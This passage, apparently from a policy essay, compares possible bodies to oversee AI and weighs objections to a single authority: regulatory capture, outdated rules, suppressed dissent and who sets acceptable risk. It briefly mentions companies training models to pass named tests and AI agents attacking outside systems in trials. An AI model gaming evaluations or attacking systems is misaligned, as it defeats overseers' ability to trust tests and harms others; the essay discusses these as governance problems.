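| Independence | Weak: company staff and sponsors | Fair: relies on dues and donors | Good from companies, weaker from government funders | Weak unless a government supervises it | Good from companies, none from governments |
| Access to evidence | Published work | Published work | Only if a law grants it | Unreleased models | Incident reports |
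| Lever | Rejection of papers | None | None of its own | The American market, if a law provides it | National regulators, where they exist |
| A government that listens | None yet | None yet | Britain perhaps, the US not now | The White House, briefly | Canada, perhaps Britain |

The academy is strong where the standards body is weak, so the two would complement each other. The companies' version of Hassabis's plan would rate lower than the version in the table because it lacks the law and the supervisor.

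### The case against a single authority

Some people would rather that no body had this kind of authority over AI, and they have good reasons.

One objection is that the field may not know enough to agree on anything worth enforcing. The US academies' judgment on AI and virus design needed qualifying after six months, and a halting rule could become outdated as quickly. The biologists dealt with this problem by starting with strict rules and relaxing them later, and an AI rule could lapse after a year unless the committee renewed it. Companies might also train their models to pass whatever test the rule named, but testers could keep some of their questions secret, as examiners do. These measures answer the objection for narrow rules on testing and containment, but not for a consensus on when human-level AI will arrive, which nobody should ask for.

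Capture is a more serious worry. An industry that pays its regulator can shape the rules, and Ferguson's remark about moats would apply to any standard that only the richest companies could afford to meet. FINRA's own history is mixed. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known investment fraud, had sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor, and FINRA's examiners did not detect the fraud, though they had no authority over the part of his business where it took place. Governments also capture scientific bodies. New administrations dismissed the EPA's entire air-pollution committee in 2021 and again in 2025. An academy that elects its own members is safer from dismissal than a committee appointed by officials, but officials can still cut its funding. Fees set by law and collected by a third party would reduce both dangers but not remove them. The objection still holds for a body without government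 oversight, which is what the companies now plan.

A recognised authority may also silence a minority that turns out to be right. In the early 1980s two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, linked stomach ulcers to a bacterium, when most specialists blamed stress and acid. An expert panel convened by the NIH accepted the finding only in 1994, but it then helped to change how doctors treated patients, so the episode is also evidence in favour of such bodies. Bommasani wants any process to record dissent, as the IPCC's does. He also warns that several bodies working in parallel would fragment the field, but that warning may be too sweeping. The NIH needed a single text in 1975, and a regulator would need one on halting training runs. For open scientific questions, two committees that disagree in public would protect a minority better than a paragraph of dissent in one report.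 A rule that restricts only a defined class of dangerous work, and otherwise lets companies research and publish freely, would also do less harm if the majority were wrong.

The last objection, that deciding how much risk is acceptable is not a scientific matter, is correct. Experts can estimate how often an AI agent attacks outside systems, but they have no special knowledge of whether one attack in 300 trials is acceptable in return for better medicines or higher wages. Bommasani accepts a version of this point when he leaves policymakers to decide how much testing should cost. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced the same problem. In 1986 it published a goal that a reactor should add no more than a tenth of one per cent to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident, and engineers then worked out how to estimate whether a reactor met it. A body for AI could split the work similarly,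 with a government choosing the limit and scientists deciding how to measure it. It would also be wise for the body to include lay members from the beginning, which the NIH committee did not do until 1978.
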